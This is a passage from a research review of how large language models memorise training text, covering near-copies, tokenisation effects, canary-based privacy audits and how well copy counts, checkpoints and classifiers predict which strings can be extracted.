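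Two years later, the same team measured more precisely how much near-copies contribute to memorisation, in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026). They continued the training of four models with one to three billion parameters and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same memorisation as a set of near-copies. A near-copy with 10 per cent of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Near-copies had a similar effect on extraction, although the team accepted approximate matches in that test.

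If these weights simply add up, a string's exposure is roughly

effective copies = exact copies + sum of the weights of its near-copies

A string that occurs once but has 100 near-copies, each differing in a tenth of its tokens, would then have the equivalent of about 61 to 66 exact copies. The true figure may be lower, because each additional exact copy tends to add less to memorisation than the one before.

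Copies of a string interrupted by random tokens also contributed to memorisation. When the team inserted one random token after every 20 tokens, the altered copy contributed 0.83 times as much as an exact copy. With ten random tokens in each gap, the figure was 0.70, and scattering the 20-token pieces separately through the training data reduced it to 0.48. The model could therefore connect pieces of a string across a gap. The team suggests that it learns to ignore the random tokens, but did not test this.

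Near-copies are common in real corpora, at least for strings that also have exact copies. In the Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated strings have a near-copy that differs in no more than four tokens, and that 10 per cent have as many near-copies as exact ones. In SlimPajama, a training corpus from which duplicate documents had already been removed, a string with 1,000 exact copies has on average about 3,000 near-copies within ten edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. By the weights above, the 3,000 closest alone would add at least 1,800 effective copies. Neither study includes similar counts for singletons, which would show how often near-copies explain their reproduction.

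In natural text, a string with many exact copies tends to have many near-copies too, so part of the rise in extraction rates that researchers attribute to exact copies may come from the near-copies.

### Larger models and looser duplicates

Two texts that are too different to act as near-copies for a small model may still act as near-copies for a larger one. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, from March 2026, compares the gradients of different texts, meaning the changes to a model's parameters that would improve its predictions of each text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other.

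The study made altered versions of 1,000 educational web texts by deleting words, changing capital letters or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, the gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike. The same corpus can therefore contain more duplicates, in effect, for a large model than for a small one.

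Shilov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Near-copies that kept a string's meaning increased memorisation only slightly more than those that did not, and paraphrases seemed to help mainly through the words they shared with the original. But the two studies measured different things. A French translation can help a model learn what an English article is about without teaching it the article's exact wording. Shilov's models were also fairly small, so the effect of meaning could be larger in current models.

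The gradient study does not test whether translations make a passage extractable. Its training experiments used exact repeats instead, because the researchers could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates. The prior-aware study offers some indirect evidence that similar passages help models reproduce exact text. Its larger models could reproduce more continuations, but a smaller share of those continuations passed the test for memorisation. This is consistent with larger models reconstructing more text from similar passages, but it could also reflect the test's threshold, which was recalculated for each model.

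### Memory of a single exposure

The best evidence that a model can memorise a sequence it has seen once comes from Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They studied Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open models whose developers published the order of the training data and many checkpoints. They chose sequences that appeared once, early in training. To exclude highly repetitive text, they kept only those that the compression program zlib could not shrink to less than 80 per cent of their length. They then gave successive checkpoints 32 tokens of each sequence and counted how many edits separated the output from the true 64-token continuation.

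The models never came close to reproducing most of the sequences. But for some, Pythia's output was more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 of training and came within ten edits by step 20,000, although the model had not trained on the sequence again. Duan and colleagues call these sequences "latent memories". Across all the sequences, the average edit distance showed no clear trend during later training.

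They then tried to recover these sequences from the earlier checkpoint by making 200 copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and keeping the closest output for each sequence. This recovered sequences that would later resurface, but not sequences that never did or that the model had not yet seen in training. Drawing 200 samples from the unchanged model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the latent sequences. The model did give them higher probabilities than the others, so a test based on probability could have detected them.

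These results show that a failed extraction test at one checkpoint does not mean the model has lost the text. They are weaker evidence that the model saw the text only once, because the team counted two passages as repeats only if they shared a run of at least 30 tokens. Two evenly spaced changes split a 64-token continuation into three runs of about 20 tokens, so a template whose versions differed only in a name and a date could count as unique even if the model had trained on hundreds of them.

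The published examples look like such templates. One is an automatic message from a chat channel for Ubuntu users, which directs Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language channel. Another is a blog's disclaimer that readers should verify product claims with the manufacturer. Automatic systems send the same message to many people, and bloggers often copy disclaimers. At one checkpoint, the model's version of the Ubuntu message included an instruction to type a "/join" command, which is not in the original passage. That would make sense if the training data contained several versions of the message.

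The test with random parameter changes does not show that the latent memories come from the single exposure. Its unseen sequences were a general sample, whereas the latent ones were sequences that the model nearly reproduced at another checkpoint. A stricter control would use unseen passages that have near-copies in the earlier training data. If random changes recovered those passages too, near-copies could explain the latent memories without any memory of the single exposure.

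Controlled experiments also suggest that near-copies help explain why models reproduce strings that seem to occur only once. In the Pythia and Hubble experiments, the researchers checked that the inserted passages did not match other training text, and a single exposure left only a weak trace. Averages can hide rare exceptions, and Duan and colleagues also found that models show no visible memory of most sequences. But no experiment described here shows a language model reproducing 50 tokens of unpredictable text after a single exposure with near-copies ruled out.

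### What a copy count of one can tell

Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 each reproduced fewer than 1 per cent of the singletons in the prefix test. The count is therefore informative for singletons as a group, because a randomly chosen one is unlikely to be extractable by that method.

For a particular string, a count of one is only the minimum number of exposures, as the McSweeney page shows. The problem is worse in a corpus without exact duplicates, where every long string has a count of one by design, so the count cannot distinguish a template from a private letter. Even a string with no near-copies can have several exposures if the model is trained on the data more than once, as Comma was.

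To attribute a reproduced string to its single copy, researchers would first have to search the corpus for near-copies, perhaps those within 50 edits. They would then compare the string with unseen strings of the same type and train a similar model without it. The clearest cases would be random strings, such as a password that someone posted once, because a model could not infer the characters from grammar or a template.

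## How tokenisation changes what counts as rare

Word counts and copy counts describe text as people read it, but a language model processes tokens. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gives common words a token of their own and builds rare words from shorter pieces. Those pieces can be common, so a rare word can look common when measured by token frequency. Tokenisation also means that the usual 50-token extraction test covers different amounts of text in different languages.

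### Byte-pair encoding on a small corpus

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token throughout the corpus, and repeats. Merges usually stay within a word. Developers choose the number of merges, which largely determines the size of the vocabulary.

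An example corpus of 25 words contains "the" ten times, "an" six times, "man" five times, "this" three times and "anthe", the name of a small moon of Saturn, once. Split into single letters, the corpus has 74 tokens.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | Tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 14 | th | 60 |
| 2 | a + n | 12 | an | 48 |
| 3 | th + e | 11 | the | 37 |
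| 4 | m + an | 5 | man | 32 |

After four merges, "the", "an" and "man" are single tokens, and "this" is still three tokens (th, i, s). The name "anthe" occurs too rarely to get its own token, so it becomes "an" followed by "the", the two most common tokens in the corpus.

Merging also leaves some tokens unused. The letters t, h, e, a, n and m are still in the vocabulary but no longer occur by themselves. Two more merges would turn "this" into a single token, and "th", the first pair to merge, would no longer occur by itself either.

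### The token-level Zipf curve

Berman and Stapleton tracked the rank-frequency curve of a collection of IMDB film reviews through successive merges. Single characters fit Zipf's law poorly. As merges accumulated, the fitted exponent moved towards 1, and by the end almost all tokens lay near the line Zipf's law predicts. Each merge replaces some occurrences of two common tokens with a new, less common one, which lowers the top of the curve and lengthens its tail.

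They also trained GPT-2 models on the reviews, tokenised with different numbers of merges. A formula based on Zipf's law overestimated the models' uncertainty about the next token by a factor of three with about 100 merges, but came close with many merges. This is surprising because the formula uses only token frequencies, while a good model also uses the preceding text. The close match may not hold for larger models and corpora.

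A Zipf-like frequency curve for tokens has a different tail from the curve for words. About half of the distinct words in a large corpus occur only once, but BPE merges only the most frequent pairs, so these words almost never become tokens. The tokeniser splits them into pieces, which count as occurrences of more common tokens.

Larger vocabularies add rarer tokens. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) compares models that differ only in vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary already had single tokens for nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up about three quarters of the text. Expanding the vocabulary mainly made token frequencies more unequal. The frequent words became slightly easier to predict, but the average loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4, which makes a typical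 rare word about nine times less probable. Kim measured loss on unseen text, so the result is about prediction rather than memorisation.

### A rare name made of common tokens

In the small corpus, a table of token frequencies puts the rarest word near the top.

| Word | Tokens | Occurrences of the word | Average count of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | 10 | 11 |
| an | an | 6 | 7 |
| man | man | 5 | 5 |
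| this | th, i, s | 3 | 3 |
| anthe | an, the | 1 | 9 |

Averaging token counts ranks "anthe" second of five. The *Memory Dial* experiment sorted text by average token frequency, so it could have made the same mistake by treating a passage about an obscure person as common if the person's name splits into common pieces.

Such a name is rare only in its combination of tokens, and models do respond to rare combinations. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ten models on chat data that contained canaries. They tried to distinguish these canaries from similar ones they had left out of the training data. Some canaries used the least common single tokens, and others used pairs of tokens that rarely occur together. The pairs were easier to detect in nine of the ten models. Length may explain part of the difference, because adding tokens to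 a canary also made it easier to detect.

### Fifty tokens can be forty words or ten

The usual extraction test uses a fixed number of tokens, but the amount of text they cover varies. Even within the Pile, 50 tokens cover much more text in web pages than on average.

The differences between languages can be larger. Developers measure them by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *FuxiTranyu* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, found higher fertility for Bengali, Hindi and Tamil than for other languages. Training the tokeniser on more balanced data often helps. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that fertility for Basque fell greatly when the developers gave 35 languages equal shares of the tokeniser's training text. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) found a similarly balanced tokeniser particularly helpful for languages with long or complex words, such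 as Finnish and Hungarian.

More data does not always lower fertility. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), increasing the share of Nepali in the tokeniser's training text had almost no effect on fertility because of how the tokeniser splits text into word-like chunks before merging.

Suppose one language needs 1.25 tokens per word and another needs 5, so that a 50-token continuation is 40 words in the first and 10 in the second. If a model gives every word of a memorised passage a probability of 98 per cent, sampling reproduces the 40-word continuation 45 per cent of the time and the 10-word continuation 82 per cent of the time. Passages in the second language seem easier to extract, although the model assigns every word the same probability. However, a 50-token prefix in that language is also only 10 words long, and shorter prefixes usually make extraction harder. Because the two effects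 oppose each other, no simple correction makes the rates comparable.

Tokenisation complicates the findings of *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured memorisation in 95 languages. In one model, the amount of training text in a language had a correlation of only −0.13 with the rate of exact memorisation, so it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The pattern was clearer among similar languages, where those with less training text tended to have higher rates. But the study measured both the training text and the test passages in tokens. In a language with high fertility, the same text is split into more tokens, and a test passage of a given token length contains less text, so part of the result may come from the tokeniser.

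Dividing a model's total prediction error by the number of bytes, instead of the number of tokens, does not make it independent of the tokeniser either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. The cost of encoding a text is then

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

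A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor but raises the second. Their product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Some tokenisers therefore score better before the model has learned anything. Comparing training passages with matched controls under the same tokeniser should remove most of this advantage, because it applies to both.

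### Exact counts depend on where tokens begin and end

A search for tokens can miss occurrences that a search for characters finds. In the small corpus, the letters "th" occur 14 times, but the token "th" occurs three times, because the other 11 are inside the token "the".

Long strings are less affected, because BPE normally splits the words in the middle of a string the same way each time. The tokens at the ends can vary. For example, many tokenisers include the preceding space in a word's token, so a word at the start of a document can have a different token from the same word in the middle of a sentence.

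Barmina and colleagues allowed for this when checking that their everyday prompts were not in the training data. They searched for each sentence under both tokenisations of its first word, and also looked for its characters in the retrieved documents. They removed 826 of 2,000 English sentences for Dolma 3 and 358 for the Common Pile. Searching under only one tokenisation could have left some of these in the test.

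The tokeniser can also change a passage's copy count by changing where the passage ends. Suppose thousands of web pages contain the same 200-character notice, followed by a different name on each page. A 50-token passage that starts at the beginning of the notice has thousands of copies if it covers 180 characters, but may occur only once if it covers 220, because it then includes the name. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this by counting strings of a fixed number of characters.

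### Vocabulary size and memorisation

In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) report the main experiments on whether the tokeniser affects memorisation itself. They trained small models on the same text with different numbers of merges, and memorisation increased with vocabulary size in three kinds of test.

In the first test, the models had to learn random labels for 367,388 pairs of sentences, which they could do only by memorising them. One type of model learned about 87 per cent of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 tokens and more than 98 per cent with 18,336. In the second test, a larger vocabulary made it easier to tell which examples a model had trained on. In the third, language models trained on 14 million questions and answers were more likely to reproduce the right answer to a question if they had a larger vocabulary. This test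 counted only complete answers, however many tokens they had, so it avoided the problem of the fixed 50-token continuation.

A larger vocabulary normally adds parameters, because each token needs its own row of numbers in the model. The pattern remained when Kharitonov and colleagues held the total number of parameters roughly constant. They then tested several other explanations:

- BPE removes redundancy from text, which might make the text easier to memorise. But larger vocabularies also helped with random strings of zeros and ones, which have no redundancy to remove.
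- Having more distinct tokens might help by itself. To test this, they replaced each token at random with one of two new versions, such as "cat1" and "cat2". This increased the vocabulary without shortening the text, and at first it made memorisation worse.
- BPE makes token frequencies more unequal and closer to Zipf's law. But memorisation still increased with vocabulary size when they kept all tokens equally common.

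They concluded that shorter sequences are the most likely cause, because the model has fewer tokens to relate to each other. Adding attention heads, which relate the tokens, also improved memorisation. The experiment with equally common tokens shows that larger vocabularies can increase memorisation without making token frequencies more Zipfian.

These models were small and made dozens or hundreds of passes through their data, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, still describes larger BPE vocabularies as leading to more memorisation. Kim's newer experiments used more realistic vocabularies but measured prediction error rather than memorisation.

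Two recent collections of models would allow a better test. TokSuite has models with 14 different tokenisers. TokEval has the same 24-layer network trained with 85 tokenisers on the same documents in the same order, so each string appears equally often in every model's training data. Schaeffer and Koyejo used these collections to study benchmark scores. An extraction test on TokEval would have to use passages of a fixed length in characters and allow for the models' different sizes, which range from 0.98 to 1.6 billion parameters.

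### Tokens that models almost never see

The far end of the token curve contains vocabulary entries that are nearly or completely absent from the model's training text. This can happen because developers often train the tokeniser on different data. One example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a range of open models for under-trained tokens. They used the numbers that represent each token inside the model to find the most suspicious 2 per cent, then prompted the model to repeat each of those tokens. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent, although the prompts made ordinary tokens very likely. Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

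A mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's seems to be a major cause of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser and model were both trained on the Pile, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B used the same tokeniser with different training text and had 178. Other under-trained tokens are fragments left over from merging, like "th" in the small corpus. One example is " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is part of the username "TheNitromeFan".

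Models can fail at simple tasks with these tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could repeat a token, spell it or give its length, and the answers often left the token out. One or two occurrences in training may not be enough to prevent this. A discussion of *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity* describes a small model in which the two least frequent tokens, which appeared only once or twice in training, were still clear outliers.

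A token that is rare in a language model's training text may have been common in the text used to train its tokeniser. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that the Reddit username "davidjl" has its own token in OpenAI's tokenisers. They used such distinctive tokens to infer which datasets a tokeniser had been trained on. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best method scored 0.771, where guessing would score 0.5, and inference was easier with larger vocabularies. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) also finds the evidence in the presence of rare tokens, and argues that the order of merges should add little. This information leaks from the published vocabulary, whether or not the language model has memorised anything.

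### Canaries made from unused tokens

Canaries made from unused tokens are unusually easy to detect, even though models handle such tokens badly. Panda and colleagues added new tokens to the models' vocabularies and used them only in canaries, each an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret token. The models trained on each canary about once. At a detection threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen canaries, the team detected 49.6 per cent of the inserted canaries in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, when the secret tokens were new, and 4.2 per cent when they were random existing tokens.

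The two findings are compatible because, as with strings of rare words, detection depends on how much training raises a string's probability, while reproduction depends on how high that probability ends up. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others, so until a token first occurs, its score can only fall. When it occurs in a canary, the upward adjustment is close to its maximum, because the model had assigned it a very low probability. No other text uses the token, so nothing else in the data could have produced the rise.

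Suppose training on the canary raises the token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. The token is then 1,000 times as likely as in a model not trained on the canary, a difference that is easy to detect. But sampling would still produce it only about once in a million attempts, and greedy decoding would never produce it. Panda and colleagues tested detection and did not try to extract the canaries.

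New tokens did not always work best. In Llama 3.2 1B, the team detected 28.2 per cent of canaries with new tokens and 44.2 per cent with random ones, although a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) raised detection with new tokens to 54.6 per cent. For these results, the models were fine-tuned to predict only the secret. When the Qwen model learned to predict the whole text, as in pretraining, detection with new tokens fell to 13.2 per cent.

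Canaries with new tokens are useful for estimating the worst case, but they don't resemble anything a user would write. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) instead generates canaries with a language model, using a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. This text is unusual enough to be memorised but closer to real data, so a test that finds no leak is more reassuring to people whose data is in the training set.

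### The best unit for predicting extraction

Rarity is better measured by counting whole strings than by counting words or tokens. Noor and colleagues varied only the number of copies of the same addresses and phone numbers, and found that more copies made extraction far more likely. The words and tokens were identical each time, so their frequencies in ordinary text could not have predicted the rise.

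Researchers should define the string by its characters, so that its length and copy count do not depend on the tokeniser, and they should also count near-copies. They still need tokens to calculate the probability that a model will produce it. Word and token frequencies can help distinguish strings with the same number of copies. A rare word in the prompt may make the model more likely to reproduce a passage, and a run of whitespace is easy to predict however often it occurs. If larger vocabularies increase memorisation in current models as they did in the 2021 experiments, the same copy count will carry a different risk of memorisation in models with different tokenisers.

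## How well frequency picks out individual memorised strings

Extraction rates rise with copy count in nearly every study, but the rise is an average over many strings, so it does not settle claim (c), that frequency identifies which individual strings a model has memorised. A developer who wants to remove risky text, or a person who wants to know whether a model can reveal their phone number, needs a prediction about a specific string.

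### Precision and recall

Suppose a developer flags every training string with at least 50 copies as a likely leak. Precision is the share of flagged strings that are extractable. Recall is the share of extractable strings that the developer flagged.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million strings have 50 or more copies each, and that 10 per cent of those are extractable, compared with 0.1 per cent of the rest. A string with at least 50 copies is then 100 times as likely to be extractable as one with fewer.

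| | Extractable | Not extractable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (50 or more copies) | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |

Only 10 per cent of the flagged strings are extractable (the precision), and the flag catches 50 per cent of all extractable strings (the recall). It misses the other half because the low-risk group is 99 times as large as the high-risk group. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the flag classifies about 99.0 per cent of strings correctly, but flagging nothing would classify about 99.8 per cent correctly.

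Makhlouf and colleagues recovered email addresses from models trained on the Pile. Flagging every address with 50 or more copies as likely to leak would have had a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 65 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 14 copies would have raised recall to 83 per cent but cut precision to 9 per cent. Both precisions exceed the 2 per cent of all addresses that leaked, so copy count is informative, but neither threshold gives a reliable list.

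### Exceptions in both directions

A high count does not guarantee that a model will reproduce a string exactly. Carlini and colleagues list strings that GPT-J got wrong despite thousands of copies in its training data. In a passage from the Apache software licence (5,526 copies), GPT-J gave the right wording but added an extra pair of slashes, which programmers use to mark a comment. In a catalogue record for the painter J. M. W. Turner (3,030 copies), it gave the wrong identification number. It continued an advertisement for hiring a rubbish container (5,652 copies) with a different list of questions for the customer.

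Near-copies probably explain many of these failures. The licence appears in many layouts, and the corpus contains many slightly different pages about rubbish containers. Greedy decoding can match only one version, so the model fails the test on the others.

GPT-J also reproduced strings with only two or three copies. One was a list of program labels ("groupby4_map", "groupby4_map_skew" and so on). Another was an equal-opportunity statement from the Boston Consulting Group, which begins with the company's name and ends in standard employment wording. Carlini and colleagues describe such strings as easily completed.

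### Sorting strings before predicting

If copy count matters for some strings and predictability for others, separate predictions for each kind might work better than a single rule. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, tested this on Pythia models. They counted a string as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They sorted strings into three classes:

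- Recitation covers strings with more than five copies, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- Reconstruction covers strings with up to five copies that follow a repeating or counting pattern, such as "181 182 183".
- Recollection covers everything else. One example is a description of the Israeli settlement of Revava, which had two copies.

The cut-off comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In Pythia 12B, the difference in perplexity between memorised and unmemorised strings was greatest at six copies. Among heavily copied strings the difference almost disappeared, so perplexity no longer helped identify the memorised ones.

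Prashanth and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on each class to estimate the probability that a string was memorised. The inputs were copy count, the number of similar passages in the corpus, token frequencies, compressibility, whether the string followed a pattern, and perplexity. They compared these regressions with a single regression for all strings and with a three-way split chosen by a computer search. Their classes gave more accurate predictions and better-calibrated probabilities than either alternative, except for recollection, where precision was low. The method therefore did worst on rare strings without an obvious pattern, the ones in the frequency tail.

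The cut-off of five copies did at least as well as cut-offs of one or ten. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) also favours a low cut-off. It trained neural networks to separate unmemorised strings, rarely copied memorised strings and other memorised strings. The networks scored 83.1 per cent when "rarely copied" meant up to five copies, 80.2 per cent when it meant up to 50 and 69.9 per cent when it meant up to 1,000.

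The regression weights are consistent with the idea that rare words aid memorisation when they are in the prompt but hinder it when they are in the continuation. Strings with predictable continuations were more likely to be memorised. So were strings with unpredictable prompts, except in the reconstruction class. In the recollection class, strings with rare tokens were less likely to be memorised.

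Prashanth and colleagues also found that copy count hardly mattered once a string had more than five copies. This seems to contradict the extraction curves, which keep rising to hundreds of copies, but the regression may hide the effect. It also included perplexity, which extra copies lower, so it may attribute some of the effect of copying to perplexity. A linear term for copy count also fits poorly if each tenfold increase has the same effect, because a few strings with thousands of copies dominate the scale.

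In Pythia 12B, 1.57 million of the 1.87 million memorised strings had more than five copies, so flagging every string with more than five copies would have a recall of 84 per cent. The precision would depend on how many non-memorised strings also have more than five copies, and the email results suggest that it could be low.

Larger models memorise more from the tail. Recollection made up 4.5 per cent of the memorised strings in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 12.5 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The published share for the 12-billion-parameter model falls to 11.3 per cent, but the counts in the same table give 13.3 per cent. Prashanth and colleagues also report a sudden late rise in reconstruction, which they tentatively attribute to a breakthrough in learning complex patterns, but by the counts its share stayed at about 3 per cent.

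### Smaller models and early checkpoints

Developers could test a smaller or partly trained model instead of analysing the text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether the strings that such Pythia models memorise predict what the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model memorises. The Pythia models suit this test because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The compute figures below are calculated from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

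| Model used as predictor | Cost, as share of full 12B training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410M, fully trained | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B, middle checkpoint | 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
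| 12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model has memorised a string, the 12-billion-parameter model almost certainly will too. That precision is impressive because the large model memorises only about 1 per cent of the tested strings. But recall matters more to a developer who wants to prevent leaks, and the smallest model misses four out of five of the strings that the large one memorises. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version concludes that neither small models nor checkpoints are reliable predictors unless the developer spends a sizeable fraction of the compute needed for the full training run.

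Carlini and colleagues' results for the GPT-Neo family show the same pattern. For each pair of models, they published the number of strings that one memorised and the other did not. Using the strings memorised by the 125-million-parameter model to predict those memorised by the six-billion-parameter model gives a precision of 94 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. Using the 2.7-billion-parameter model instead gives 88 and 72 per cent. Their sample over-represented duplicated strings, which may be easier for small models to memorise, so recall on ordinary text could be lower.

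The strings a small model misses are probably disproportionately rare, since rare strings make up a growing share of what models memorise as they get larger. If so, the method would be weakest for private text that occurs only a few times.

At an early checkpoint, the probabilities a model assigns to strings can predict later memorisation better than exact matches can. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, chose 128 strings, half of which Pythia 1B had memorised by the end of training. Both halves contained equal numbers of strings with up to five copies and with more than five, so copy count could not explain much of the result. After 10,000 training steps, about 7 per cent of the total, the model's loss on each string was enough to classify 84.4 per cent of them correctly by whether they were memorised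 at the end of training.

Adding gradient-based measures raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent. The gradients of memorised strings agreed more closely with the updates from their own copies. For heavily copied strings, updates from other text tended to point in the opposite direction, which may be why the model needed repeated copies to retain them. The gradient measures helped more in larger models. For Pythia 6.9B, they raised accuracy at the same point in training from 77.3 to 88.3 per cent.

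A classifier with these accuracies would have low precision on a real corpus, where far fewer than half of strings are memorised. If it misclassified 9.4 per cent of memorised strings and 9.4 per cent of the others, and 1.3 per cent of all strings were memorised, only about 11 per cent of the strings it flagged would be memorised. Computing the gradients for a whole corpus is also impractical.

The memorisation labels are also uncertain. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the extraction test on strings that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorised, 10 to 20 per cent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. If two tokens have nearly the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and one wrong token is enough to fail the test. No predictor can be expected to classify such borderline strings correctly.

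### Token frequency at the boundary

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia models 32 tokens of training text and compared how common the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation were. The average token in these passages occurs about 1.7 billion times in the Pile. For strings that Pythia 12B reproduced, the first token of the continuation occurred on average 39 million more times than the last token of the prompt. For strings where it got every token wrong, the first token of the continuation occurred on average about a billion fewer times.

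They call this jump the boundary effect and suggest that a common first token makes the rest easier to memorise. But the way they grouped the strings could produce much of the effect. A string enters the unmemorised group only if the model gets the first token wrong, and rare tokens are harder to guess. Prompt tokens are not selected this way, so token frequency would drop at the boundary whether or not the first token affects memory of the rest. The drop is also an average over very unequal frequencies, so it cannot show whether a particular string was memorised.

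Chen and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict, for each token in a continuation, whether Pythia would reproduce it correctly. The network used Pythia's hidden states (the internal values it computes while generating text) and measures such as token frequency. It was right for about 80 per cent of tokens, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. It classified every token correctly in only 5 to 11 per cent of continuations, depending on the model and the length. Most of those were continuations that Pythia had largely failed to reproduce, so the network was better at recognising unmemorised text than memorised text.

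### Privacy scores and copy count

Noor and colleagues also tested whether scores used to detect training data could predict which of the addresses and phone numbers they had inserted would leak. They compared exposure, the rank-based score from the canary experiments, with a newer membership test called Window-Based Comparison.

The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen extracted value scored higher than a randomly chosen unextracted one, so guessing would give 0.50. Noor and colleagues did not evaluate copy count this way, but its scores can be calculated from their extraction rates. All figures are for models trained without privacy protection.

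| Model | Copy count | Exposure | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

In every model, copy count identified the extracted values far better than either privacy score did. The membership test did little better than guessing in three of the four models. In a separate audit, however, it scored above 0.96 for several models at distinguishing training values from unseen ones.

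Exposure's poor result is surprising, because a value with a high probability should be easy to extract. The result may be poor because the loss used to compute the score also covers the text around the value. A predictable sentence before an address could then give the address a high score even if the model had not learned it.

The experiment is an unusually favourable test of copy count as a predictor of memorisation because, unlike a natural corpus, it had the same type of text at every count. Even so, copy count cannot distinguish between values with the same number of copies.

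### Predicting among strings with the same count

Predictors that don't use copy count can still work very well. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". They fine-tuned models on a million web passages without duplicate sequences. A classifier based on compressibility and other models' predictions predicted which passages a student would memorise, with 99.4 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall.

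This is less of a forecast than it seems, because the other models had already trained on the same passages. The student memorised 706 passages, and both the teacher and an ordinary model of the student's size had memorised 676 of them. Flagging every passage that both had memorised would give a recall of 96 per cent. Precision would be only 49 per cent, because the student did not memorise another 696 of the flagged passages, so the classifier does improve on this rule.

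The memorised passages were easy to compress and had low perplexity, and models from the same family tended to memorise the same ones. But models from three different families (Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3) trained on the same data had no memorised passages in common, although largely the same passages were compressible for all three. Differences in tokenisation may explain part of this lack of overlap. If the result holds more widely, no property of the text alone can identify the memorised strings for every model.

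Other measures of the text are weaker predictors. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models, measured the share of distinct tokens in each sequence. Less varied sequences overlapped more with the model's output, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.45 in two stages of training, which means variety explained 29 and 20 per cent of the variation in overlap. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026) instead counted how many prompt tokens a model must combine to identify the right continuation. In artificial data, this number predicted which sequences a model would memorise first, but altering natural text in a similar way had no detectable effect.

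### How the predictors compare

The table below ranks the main predictors roughly by how well they combine precision and recall. The last column shows how rare the outcome was, because high precision is harder when few strings are extractable.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Share of strings reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using other models trained on the same data | 99% | 100% | 0.07% of the full dataset |
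| Late checkpoint of the same model | 94% | 92% | About 1% |
| Fully trained model of about half the size | 88% | 80% | About 1% |
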